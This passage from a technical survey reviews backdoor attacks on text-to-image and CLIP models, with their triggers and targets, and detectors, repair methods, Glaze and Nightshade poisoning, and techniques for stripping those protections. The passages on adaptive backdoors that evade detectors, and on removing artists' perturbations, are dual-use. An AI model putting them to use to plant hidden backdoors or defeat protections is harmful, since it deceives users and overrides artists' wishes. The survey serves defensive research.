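| BadT2I | image-caption pairs for fine-tuning | an invisible character, or the sentence "I like this photo." |
| Rickrolling | the text encoder | a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o" |
| EvilEdit | weights in the cross-attention layers | "beautiful cat" |
| MasqLoRA | a LoRA file | "cool car" |

BadT2I works through training data, as does Nightshade, a tool artists use to poison text-to-image models through their own pictures. EvilEdit needs neither data nor training. A LoRA file is a small set of extra weights that users load on top of a model, for instance to add a style, so even a user who has carefully checked the main model can load a backdoor with the LoRA file.

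*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of attack by their effect on the image: replacing one object with another, inserting a patch, changing the style, and producing the same fixed image every time. The first three are harder to detect because they leave most of the image free to vary.

### Checkpoint, prompt and repair

For image generators too, scanning a checkpoint, checking a prompt for a trigger and removing a backdoor are separate problems. AMDET scans a checkpoint's text encoder, but a clean text encoder gives no evidence about the attention weights, which EvilEdit edits. STEDF, a 2026 method, looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights and in its behaviour over the denoising steps.

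Most backdoor detectors for image generators only check whether a prompt contains a trigger. A service can use them to refuse triggered requests, but they don't help someone choosing a checkpoint, because they find nothing until somebody enters the trigger.

### T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I

T2IShield detects triggers using the model's cross-attention weights, which form a map of the picture for each word of the prompt. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "umbrella" have different maps. A trigger word takes over the attention patterns of the other words, so their maps look alike. One version of T2IShield, FTT, measures how alike the maps are with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) and compares the result with a threshold. The other, CDA, uses covariance matrices to compare the maps in finer detail.

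UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It generates a picture from each of several variants of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures barely differ.

NaviT2I masks the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the model's neuron activations change in the early denoising steps. Removing "dog" should change the activations more than removing "a", so NaviT2I adjusts each change for how much the masking alters the prompt's meaning. It flags the prompt if one word's adjusted change still stands out, using a threshold set on clean prompts.

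Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, ran these detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from COCO. The detectors included DAA-S, which tracks how attention to the end-of-prompt marker changes during denoising, and their own detector, SET. The VillanDiffusion attack makes the model produce a fixed picture. The IBA attack uses a sentence structure as its trigger, and its designers trained it to leave few traces inside the model. The figures are AUCs.

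| Attack | T2IShield (CDA) | UFID | NaviT2I | DAA-S | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.9% | 37.4% | 99.9% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 82.0% | 99.6% |
| BadT2I | 99.8% | 28.7% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| EvilEdit | 45.0% | 49.0% | 70.8% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| IBA | 5.5% | 13.7% | 54.9% | 78.3% | 92.9% |

UFID works only against the backdoor that outputs a fixed picture. T2IShield fails on EvilEdit and IBA, and NaviT2I is little better than guessing on IBA. T2IShield's AUC of 5.5% on IBA is much worse than guessing, because it nearly always rates triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. IBA's training apparently overshot and made the attention maps for triggered prompts look more normal than those for clean prompts. A defender who knew this could reverse the test, but then it would fail on Rickrolling and BadT2I.

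### Scaling the attention scores

SET disturbs the model and measures its reaction. It multiplies the cross-attention scores $S=QK^T/\sqrt{d}$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

SET records how far $R^{\lambda}$ moves from $R^{1}$ in the first five denoising steps, for factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. A small network then learns the region where these shifts fall for 1,000 clean prompts, and SET flags any prompt whose shifts fall outside it.

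A hypothetical example has two words, with values 1 and 0. In an ordinary prompt, the first word's score is higher by 1, while in a triggered prompt, the trigger's score is higher by 6.

| Prompt | Output, factor 1 | Output, factor 7 | Output, factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| triggered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Raising the scores moves the ordinary output by 0.27 but barely moves the triggered output, since the trigger already dominates. Lowering them moves the triggered output by 0.23 and the ordinary output by 0.18. This may be why SET works best with factors both above and below 1.

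Li and colleagues also give a proof that clean and triggered prompts react differently, but it assumes that their average sensitivities to scaling differ, which is most of what needs explaining. The proof also holds only for scaling factors close to 1.

SET's sensitivity to its settings is a bigger concern. Its average AUC over the five attacks was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. Using three denoising steps instead of five lowered it to 42.0%, and using seven lowered it to 68.3%. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no way to find such a narrow optimum. Even at the best settings, SET's accuracy on IBA was only 64.9% although it ranked the prompts well, so its threshold was in the wrong place.

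### BlackMirror: comparing the picture with the prompt

A customer of an online image service sees only the prompt and the picture. BlackMirror works with these, in four steps:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
2. Objects in both the prompt and the picture count as safe. Objects in only one of them are suspicious.
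3. BlackMirror deletes some safe objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures.
4. The vision-language model answers whether each suspicious object is in each new picture. If an unrequested object is almost certainly present in all of them, or a requested one almost certainly absent, BlackMirror flags the prompt.

Suppose "beautiful dog" is a trigger that produces zebras, and the prompt is "a beautiful dog beside an umbrella". The picture shows a zebra, an umbrella and a tree. The umbrella is safe because the prompt asked for it, so it is deleted from the prompt, and five new pictures are generated from "a beautiful dog". If all five show a zebra but only one shows a tree, the tree appeared by chance and the zebra probably did not. Without this check, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93.06% of clean prompts on average, compared with 15.09% with it.

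Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with separate checks for objects, patches and styles. They report an average recall of 95.42%, compared with 79.55% for UFID, which wrongly flagged 48.78% of clean prompts. UFID did better on backdoors that produce a fixed picture, with a false positive rate of 0% compared with 28.12% for BlackMirror. The paper's text puts BlackMirror's false positive rate below 5% for object replacement, but its table gives 14.29% for BadT2I and 10.34% for EvilEdit. Many of the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 prompts per table cell.

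BlackMirror shows why it flagged a backdoor by identifying the object that should not be in the generated image. But it relies on the backdoor working every time, so it could miss a trigger that works only occasionally.

### Backdoor Sentinel: jumps in the predicted noise

An auditor may be able to get more access than a customer without receiving the model's weights. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a service give auditors the noise its model predicts at each step. Its detector, TNC-Detect, measures the mean squared difference between predictions at neighbouring steps. This difference tends to jump when a backdoor takes effect.

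TNC-Detect compares each difference with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at that step across 500 clean prompts, and flags the prompt if any difference exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$. A fixed $k$ of 3 would cause many false alarms because each prompt undergoes many checks. If the differences were independent and normally distributed, about 4% of clean prompts would fail at least one of 30 checks, and about a third would fail at least one of 300. TNC-Detect therefore varies $k_t$ from 2.5 for steps that naturally vary a lot to 6 for the steadiest ones.

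On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector averaged 86.1% accuracy over five attacks, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. It scored 93.8% on BadT2I with an invisible character as the trigger, but only 74.4% on EvilEdit and 74.9% on a backdoor planted by personalization, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model a new object. It needed only about eight denoising steps on average. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which generates images with a different kind of network, it reached 76.7% and 85.4% on the two versions of BadT2I, while NaviT2I performed at chance.

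### NDDL: learning how denoising normally goes

Most detectors that inspect the model's internals look for a sign left by a particular kind of backdoor. NDDL (Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning), from September 2026, instead learns how the model behaves on clean prompts and flags departures from that behavior. Li and colleagues observed that the statistics of clean runs change from step to step in much the same way whatever the prompt describes.

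At each step $t$, NDDL condenses the state of the model into a list of numbers $r_t$:

| Source | What NDDL measures |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention, first layer | how widely attention spreads over the words, how complex the maps are, each word's share, how much the parallel attention heads disagree |
| Latent image | the size of each channel, its change since the last step, how abruptly that change varies, its energy in coarse, medium and fine detail |
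| Predicted noise | the size and variance of each channel, its change since the last step, its energy in the same three bands |

The spread of attention, for example, is the entropy $-\sum_n A_n\log A_n$ of the words' attention weights $A_n$. The entropy is 1.39 for four words with equal weights, but 0.17 if a trigger has weight 0.97 and the other three words have 0.01 each.

A small neural network $G_\theta$ trains on clean prompts to predict how the list will change, and NDDL measures the error of each prediction:

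$$\hat r_{t+1}=r_t+G_\theta(r_t,t),\qquad E_t=\frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. It then averages the errors within short windows $W_i$ of five steps, and the prompt's score is the highest average:

$$S(p)=\max_i\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{t\in W_i}E_t$$

NDDL's threshold is the mean score of clean validation prompts plus a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. If the mean is 0.10, the standard deviation 0.02 and the multiple 3, the threshold is 0.16. A triggered prompt with window averages of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.09 scores 0.25, the highest of the three, so NDDL flags it. Averaging all three windows would give 0.14, and the prompt would pass. Steps 16 to 30 of 50 gave the best detection.

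In the theory behind NDDL, $\delta_t$ is the shift that the backdoor adds at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the predictor's largest error. A clean prompt's error is then at most $\eta_t$ and a triggered prompt's is at least $\lVert\delta_t\rVert-\eta_t$ (before squaring), so the two ranges cannot overlap if $\lVert\delta_t\rVert > 2\eta_t$. This assumes that the predictor is as accurate in states that only triggered prompts reach as it is elsewhere, although it never trained on them. Whether real backdoors cause shifts that large has to be tested by experiment.

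To locate the trigger, NDDL replaces each word $w_i$ in turn with neutral words such as "the" or "with" and computes how much the score falls:

$$C_i=S(p)-\mathrm{median}_v\,S\big(p^{(i\to v)}\big)$$

Trigger words can be located by replacing the words of a prompt one at a time and seeing which replacement lowers the score most. If replacing "beautiful" in "a beautiful cat on a sofa" lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.11, and replacing "sofa" lowers it only to 0.24, "beautiful" is the suspected trigger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL found every trigger word in 98.8% of prompts with a one-word trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger, compared with 96.8% and 81.5% for NaviT2I. The search is slow because each replacement requires another run of the model.

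### NDDL's accuracy by attack and model

Li and colleagues tested five attacks, including STEBA, a recent method that plants backdoors with less computation. Each cell gives accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then on XL, measured with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5% / 64.8% | 84.8% / 84.3% | 96.3% / 93.2% | 99.3% / 98.2% | 99.0% / 98.7% |
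| EvilEdit | 62.5% / 65.3% | 85.3% / 83.5% | 94.8% / 96.2% | 98.0% / 98.8% | 98.5% / 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1% / 65.8% | 81.3% / 86.8% | 91.3% / 90.7% | 97.5% / 96.3% | 98.2% / 98.1% |
| Rickrolling | 62.0% / 55.8% | 85.5% / 81.3% | 88.0% / 84.1% | 96.2% / 96.5% | 98.2% / 97.3% |
| STEBA | 52.7% / 52.8% | 73.3% / 75.8% | 79.8% / 70.8% | 89.3% / 83.3% | 96.8% / 97.2% |

STEDF is almost as good, except on STEBA. NDDL loses some accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-alpha, which use transformers instead of the older U-Net design. The attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 was Rickrolling, but the paper doesn't name the one on PixArt-alpha.

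| Model | UFID | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 42.2% | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| PixArt-alpha | 52.5% | 85.5% | 92.3% |

NDDL needs all three sources of data. Against BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method had an accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 63.5% for attention alone, 59.5% for the latent image alone and 58.7% for the noise alone.

For every detector on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, the paper's AUC is oddly close to the detector's accuracy, within two points. A detector with an AUC of 84.6%, as T2IShield has on BadT2I, would usually reach an accuracy of about 76%, not the 84.8% in the table. The figures would agree this closely if the team had computed the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores.

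### Four studies of one attack

The older detectors look much stronger in the NDDL tests than elsewhere. The next table shows their accuracy on EvilEdit in all four 2026 papers, using the better version of T2IShield where a paper tested both. The accuracy in the BlackMirror row is calculated from recall and false positive rates.

| Tests in | Model | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | The paper's own detector |
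|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDDL | 1.5 | 85.3% | 62.5% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 1.4 | 51.0% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| SET | 1.4 | 49.7% | 51.8% | 61.2% | 65.1% |
| BlackMirror | 1.5 | 34.8% | 64.4% | 72.0% | 87.7% |

The model version is not the reason, since Wang and colleagues measured 66.1% for NaviT2I on version 1.5 too. The prompts differ more, because the NDDL team took theirs from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts people wrote for image generators, while the SET and Backdoor Sentinel teams used COCO captions.

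The strength of the backdoor may also affect detection accuracy. In the Backdoor Sentinel experiments, EvilEdit succeeded only 46.8% of the time. A detector that flagged a prompt exactly when the backdoor worked would have an accuracy of 73.4% there, about what TNC-Detect achieved. NDDL's 98.5% is therefore not evidence that it would beat TNC-Detect by 24 points on the same prompts and backdoored model, and none of the papers makes that comparison.

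### Removing the backdoor

After TNC-Detect flags a prompt, its companion TNC-Detox can repair the model. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording, so each version contains the trigger, wherever it appeared in the original. The backdoored model and a reference model then each generate an image for every version. The reference model can have backdoors of its own, as long as it behaves normally on this prompt.

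If $x_{\mathrm{ref},t}$ and $x_{\mathrm{poison},t}$ are the two pictures with noise $\epsilon$ added for step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt, the repair minimizes

$$\lVert\hat\epsilon(x_{\mathrm{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2+0.1\,\cos\big(\hat\epsilon(x_{\mathrm{ref},t},t,c),\,\hat\epsilon(x_{\mathrm{poison},t},t,c)\big)$$

The first term teaches the model to produce the ordinary picture despite the trigger. The second pushes the model's noise predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts generation of the attacker's picture. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where TNC-Detect found jumps, and takes about three minutes on one Nvidia A100.

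Wang and colleagues compared it with UCE and REFACT, which erase a concept from the model and need the trigger as input. The last row gives the FID, which measures the distance between a set of images generated from clean prompts and a set from an unpoisoned model, so lower is better.

| | No repair | UCE | REFACT | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, BadT2I character | 100% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
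| ASR, BadT2I sentence | 100% | 0.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| ASR, EvilEdit | 46.8% | 0.6% | 37.3% | 4% |
| ASR, personalization | 92.9% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 2% |
| Average FID on clean prompts | 42.9 | 90.2 | 43.0 | 42.4 |

UCE removes most of these backdoors but badly damages ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues report that their repair invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples, but this figure includes the 15% on which the attacks had already failed. The repair starts from one flagged prompt, so a second backdoor with a different trigger might well remain.

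### Attackers who know the detector

Of the four 2026 papers, only *Backdoor Sentinel* describes adaptive tests. In one, the attacker added a training penalty that made neighbouring noise predictions more alike. TNC-Detect became less accurate as the penalty grew, but the pictures also got clearly worse, with and without the trigger. In another, the attacker trained the BadT2I backdoor only on the late denoising steps that TNC-Detect doesn't check. The attack never succeeded, probably because those steps determine fine detail rather than what the picture shows.

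Changing the guidance strength, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, harmed detection more. TNC-Detect lost much of its accuracy when this setting differed from the value used for the clean baseline. Image services often let users change it, and the backdoor still worked every time, so the defender needs a separate baseline for each value.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* mentions adaptive settings in its introduction but reports no experiment on them. The nearest substitute is IBA, whose training to suppress internal traces undermined T2IShield and NaviT2I. The other three papers did not test against IBA, so it is unknown whether NDDL's model of normal denoising would expose a backdoor trained to look normal.

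## What model trainers can do about images treated with Glaze and Nightshade

The detectors for image generators look for a trigger in the prompt, so they don't help against poison that acts on ordinary words such as "dog". Artists can make this kind of poison with Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago computer science group that had earlier released Glaze. Both programs add faint changes to artists' own pictures before they post them. Artists use these changes to defend against models that learn from their work without permission, but the changes also poison the data of anyone who trains on web images.

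### How Glaze disguises a style

An imitator who wants pictures in a living artist's style can download about 20 of her works and fine-tune Stable Diffusion on them, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, try to make those 20 pictures misleading. Their program works in three steps:

1. It picks a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own.
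2. A style-transfer model repaints her picture $x$ in the target style $T$. The result, $\Omega(x,T)$, shows the same scene.
3. The program searches for a small change $\delta$ that gives her picture nearly the same features as the repainted one.

The third step minimizes

$$\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\,0\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder that compresses a picture into the generator's latent. LPIPS estimates how visible a change is to people, $p$ is the most the program allows, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Because the two pictures differ only in style, the search spends nearly all of its allowance on style.

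Suppose the artist makes charcoal drawings of harbours and the target style is Van Gogh's. Visitors to her website still see charcoal, but the encoder's output for each drawing is close to its output for a harbour painted in thick oils. A model fine-tuned on these pictures links her name with thick brushstrokes.

More than 1,100 artists evaluated Glaze. They rated the protection successful about 93% of the time for treated pictures, compared with about 4% for untreated ones. The rate was 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were treated, and above 92% on Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains style models for its customers. Over 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures with this level of change, and nearly a third would have accepted plainly visible changes.

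### How Nightshade corrupts a word

Nightshade targets the general models that everybody uses. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, start from the observation that even a huge dataset holds few examples of most things. In a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%). So an attacker who targets one word has to outweigh only the images captioned with that word.

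To attack "dog", Nightshade takes a real photo of a dog with a caption about a dog. It has an open model generate "a photo of a cat", then changes the dog photo slightly until its features resemble those of the cat. This is a clean-label poison because people still see a dog and the caption is still true. It is potent because the generated cats are all typical cats, so the poisoned photos push the model in the same direction, while ordinary dog photos vary so much that their effects partly cancel out.

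Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and updated three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 new pairs each. About 100 treated pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in all four. With 50, the attack already succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, meaning that a CLIP classifier did not recognise the requested concept in the generated picture. An attack using plain mislabelled pairs needed 500 to 1,000 of them.

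The damage spreads to related words. In Stable Diffusion XL, 100 pictures aimed at one concept also spoiled its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog", 76% of the time. Attacking 250 concepts at once, with 100 pictures each, made the model worse at everything and raised its FID from 15.0 to 39.6. Those 25,000 treated pictures would be a fifth of the training data if the update again used 100,000 clean pairs.

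### The imitator and the large trainer

The two programs face different opponents, who have different ways to respond.

| | Someone imitating one artist | Someone training a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures used | about 20 | hundreds of millions or more |
| Share that is treated | perhaps all | tiny |
| Dropping treated pictures | leaves nothing to train on | costs almost nothing |
| Judging the result by eye and trying again | easy | slow and expensive |

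A hundred treated pictures are a much smaller threat to a billion-image training run than the experiments might suggest. For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the number of treated pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the clean pairs related to the concept as the clean data grew. Their million-pair dataset had an average of 2,260 such pairs per concept, so about 45 treated pictures would be enough. The three larger models were originally trained on an average of 986,000 related pairs per concept, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000. In Carlini and Terzis's attacks on CLIP, however, the strength of the attack seemed to depend more on the number of planted pairs than on their share of the data.

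The updates were small, so 100 treated pictures were enough. If 986,000 of 600 million pairs relate to a concept, a random 100,000 pairs contain about 160 clean pictures of it, compared with the 100 treated ones. Companies that regularly update a finished model on small batches of new images therefore have more reason to worry than those that train from scratch on everything at once.

Artists could produce 20,000 treated pictures, since people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. But they would have to aim at the same concept, and preferably at the same false target. If one artist turned dogs into cats and another turned them into bicycles, their pictures would partly cancel out, as ordinary photos do. Shan and colleagues suggest that copyright owners coordinate. Disney, for example, could treat its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on who poisons "mermaid".

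Nightshade's developers measured its effects only on models they had trained or updated themselves, and they report no damage to a deployed generator. The studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed below are also laboratory tests, so they don't show that treated images have ever harmed a commercial model. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such harm, because a company that noticed a bad update could restore the previous version without telling anyone.

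### Dropping pairs and rewriting captions

Shan and colleagues also tested standard defenses against Nightshade. They made 300 treated images for each concept and let each of the three filters discard 10% of the clean data.

| Defense | Treated pictures found | Drop in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pairs with unusually high training loss | 47% | under 5% |
| Remove pairs whose image and caption match badly | 47% | under 4% |
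| Remove pairs with unusual gradients | under 32% | not given |
| Write new captions for all images | does not look for them | under 6% |

The first two filters left about 159 of the 300 pictures, more than the attack needs. If the artists had planted only 100, the same filters would have left 53, and the attack would have been weaker, though it probably still would have worked more than half the time.

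Comparing images with captions caught 89% of the plain mislabelled pairs but did much worse on Nightshade images. Nightshade changes the features that the generator's encoder extracts, and these changes carry over poorly to the matching model, which still places an altered picture of a dog near other dogs. Shan and colleagues say a trainer might build a matching model that is sensitive to the changes, but they didn't try it.

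Replacing the captions fails for a similar reason. The original caption was correct, so a captioning model that looks at the treated photo writes "dog" again. The pair would be harmless only if the caption said "cat", which is what the photo resembles in the encoder's features.

A trainer could change the encoder instead. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an image autoencoder trained to be less sensitive to small perturbations. It accurately reconstructed pictures treated with Glaze and two similar tools, while Stable Diffusion's standard autoencoder reconstructed them poorly. Its developers also fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images, some treated with Nightshade, to test its resistance to poisoning. Merely using a different model is not enough, because when Shan and colleagues made the poison with one model and trained another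 on it, the attack still succeeded 72% to 90% of the time.

### Cleaning pictures before fine-tuning

An imitator with only 20 treated pictures needs them for training, so she has to clean them instead of dropping them. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested how well this works against Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but did not test Nightshade. Like Glaze, Mist misleads the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth disrupts the network that predicts noise.

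The team used four cleaning methods. The simplest adds a little random noise to the picture. Another, DiffPure, has an image generator redraw it. Noisy upscaling adds noise and then runs an upscaler, a model that adds detail to rough images and was trained to remove this kind of noise. The fourth, IMPRESS++, is an optimization method that needs the model's weights. All four rely on the perturbation being easier to destroy than the picture.

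Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 treated pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they generated pictures for ten prompts with every combination of three protection tools and five ways of imitating (the four cleaning methods and none). Five crowd workers compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's untreated work, giving 7,500 judgements of style and 7,500 of quality. The success rate is the share of judgements that favour the imitation made from treated pictures. Perfect protection would give 0%, and at 50% the protection makes no difference.

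Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% for every tool, with similar rates for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). Even without cleaning, imitation from Glaze-treated images succeeded 30% of the time, although the original Glaze study implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute this gap to small differences in the imitator's fine-tuning script, such as the software library and settings, which artists can't control.

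When human raters chose the best of the four methods for each picture, the imitations beat those from untreated work. This exaggerates the advantage, because the comparison model had only one attempt, but it fairly reflects what a determined imitator can do.

The Glaze study and this one also differ in whom they asked and what they asked them. Shan and colleagues asked artists whether the protection had worked, and the artists counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two imitations. They had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. They argue that ordinary viewers matter because they are potential customers. Protection varied a great deal between artists and worked best for those whose untreated work the model already imitated badly.

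After Hönig and colleagues shared their findings, the Glaze team released version 2.1 to resist these methods. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team also replied that noisy upscaling and DiffPure lose information and so reduce picture quality. *GLEAN* reports promising results from a cleaning model trained on pictures treated with version 2.1, so the improvement may not have lasted long.

### LightShed: finding the perturbation and subtracting it

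Large trainers have to find a few treated pictures among billions. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for learning what the perturbations look like. Because anyone can download the protection programs, a trainer can treat as many pictures as she likes and learn from the results.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes LightShed, which trains an autoencoder to output only a picture's perturbation, $\hat\delta$. Like NDDL, LightShed then computes an entropy, but it uses the share of pixels in $\hat\delta$ with each value instead of attention weights, and it measures the entropy in bits (base-2 logarithms). If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture, $x$, and computes a cleaned version, $x-\hat\delta$.

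The autoencoder's output should be almost blank for an untreated photo, but it contains a pattern for a treated one. If 99% of the output pixels have one value and 1% have another, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If eight values are equally common, it is 3 bits. Any threshold between the two separates these invented examples. The perturbation is still much more regular than a natural picture, which is why an autoencoder can learn to reproduce it. Martin and colleagues found that applying several protections in turn to the same picture makes the result easier to detect.

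Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. An attacker might need 20,000 treated pictures to poison one concept in a very large dataset. At that detection rate, about four would get through, far too few for the attack to work. The true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If 10,000 clean pictures produced no false alarm, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 pictures in a billion. That loss would be small for a trainer who already discards most of her data for quality.

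The tool makers could change the perturbation, but they would have to publish the new version for artists to use it, and the trainer could download it too. Pictures already online would keep the old perturbation.

### Cleaning with an ordinary image generator

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* that trainers no longer need special tools. They gave protected images to models that edit images on request, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and simply told them to remove the noise. This worked against six protection schemes, among them watermarks and tools against face manipulation.

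For art styles, they tested cleaning on 19 Van Gogh pictures treated with Mist. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the cleaned pictures, then used a CLIP model to classify the style of the pictures the fine-tuned model generated.

| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Van Gogh is the first guess | Van Gogh is among the first three |
|---|---|---|
| treated with Mist | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| cleaned with INSIGHT, a specialized method | 0.7% | 48.2% |
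| cleaned with FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% |

FLUX clearly undid more of the protection than INSIGHT, but the test is narrow. Stable Diffusion was trained on many Van Gogh images, so a little-known living artist might be harder to imitate. Both the Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues consider CLIP scores an unreliable measure of style. In a user study by Pleimling and colleagues, their approach significantly outperformed LightShed on Mist. LightShed may still do well on Nightshade, where its detection was nearly perfect.

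Including the image editor in the search for a perturbation did not produce one that survived the cleaning for either of the schemes tried.

Cleaning every picture would take a large trainer a lot of compute. If an image generator took one second to clean each picture, a billion pictures would need about 278,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the 150,000 that Shan and colleagues cite for training the first Stable Diffusion. Cleaning also doesn't identify which pictures artists had treated. The trainer would therefore want to run a detector first, and could then drop the flagged pictures or clean only those.

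### The dispute over protecting artists

Trainers and artists disagree most about whether to drop treated images or clean them. In the Glaze survey, 97% of the artists expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Many objected mainly to the lack of consent. One wrote that they would have no problem with the models if developers asked permission and paid.

The tool makers argue that artists have little else to rely on. Opt-out lists and do-not-crawl notices are voluntary, outsiders can't verify whether a company respects them, and lawsuits take years. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring these notices risky enough that licensing pictures becomes more attractive. Shan and colleagues add that Nightshade would still serve its purpose if trainers detected treated pictures and dropped them, because artists want their pictures left out of training. The perturbation would then work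 as a "do-not-train" mark in the picture itself.

This is a good answer to a trainer who filters, but LightShed weakens it. If a trainer can subtract the perturbation with little more effort than it takes to detect it, the perturbation no longer keeps the picture out of the training set. It still shows that the artist objected, so a trainer who removes it can't easily claim to have taken the picture unknowingly.

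Critics such as Hönig and colleagues say the tools give artists a false sense of security. Artists can't recall a picture once somebody has downloaded it, and if they later replace it with a better-protected copy, the old one may remain in a web archive. An imitator can therefore wait for a method that defeats the protection the artist chose before posting. The perturbation also slightly degrades the artist's work. Hönig and colleagues recommend non-technical protection instead. Foerster, quoted in University of Cambridge coverage of LightShed, says artists "are still at risk" and need better tools.

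The Glaze team acknowledges in its paper that a future countermeasure could expose pictures artists have already treated, and says it repeatedly told users this. It presents Glaze as a partial defense for the years before laws catch up. But Hönig and colleagues point out that their best methods for getting around Glaze used techniques that predate it, so artists had no such period of safety from imitators who knew those techniques.

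Whether Glaze helps an artist depends on whether she would post her work without it. More than 95% of the artists in the survey post their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or remove pictures because of AI. If an artist would post anyway, Glaze gives her some protection against careless imitators but takes a few minutes of computing and slightly lowers image quality. She may be worse off if she would have kept her work offline but posts it because she trusts Glaze.

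Nightshade is less open to this objection because it doesn't claim to protect any one artist's style. Its value depends on whether trainers fear it, and a trainer who can detect treated images has little reason to, because she could leave them all out and lose little data. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded a combined 8.8 million times. Even if every download had led to ten treated pictures online, those pictures would make up only 1.5% of a collection the size of LAION-5B. Leaving them out would protect the model and respect the artists' wishes.

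## When the attacker knows the defense: BadCLIP++

After researchers found ways to clean pictures treated with Glaze, its developers changed the program. Backdoor attackers can respond to a new defense in the same way, because defenders usually publish their methods and often their code. Yet many of the attacks tested so far are older than the defenses they were tested against. Blend dates from 2017 and WaNet from 2021, and neither was designed to get past CleanCLIP or TraceGuard.

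### How a newer attack changes the results

BadCLIP, a 2024 attack, was the hardest case in many of the repair experiments. Siyuan Liang and colleagues published its successor, BadCLIP++, in February 2026. The new version keeps the planted captions plausible and makes the backdoor harder to remove through later training. Liang also worked on BadCLIP and on two defenses, CleanerCLIP and UBT. UBT picks out suspicious pairs and trains the model to forget them.

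The team backdoored OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with each attack and then applied the defenses. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | UBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.00% | 17.13% | 38.77% | 0.00% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 14.24% | 2.05% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 89.60% | 1.61% | 0.02% |
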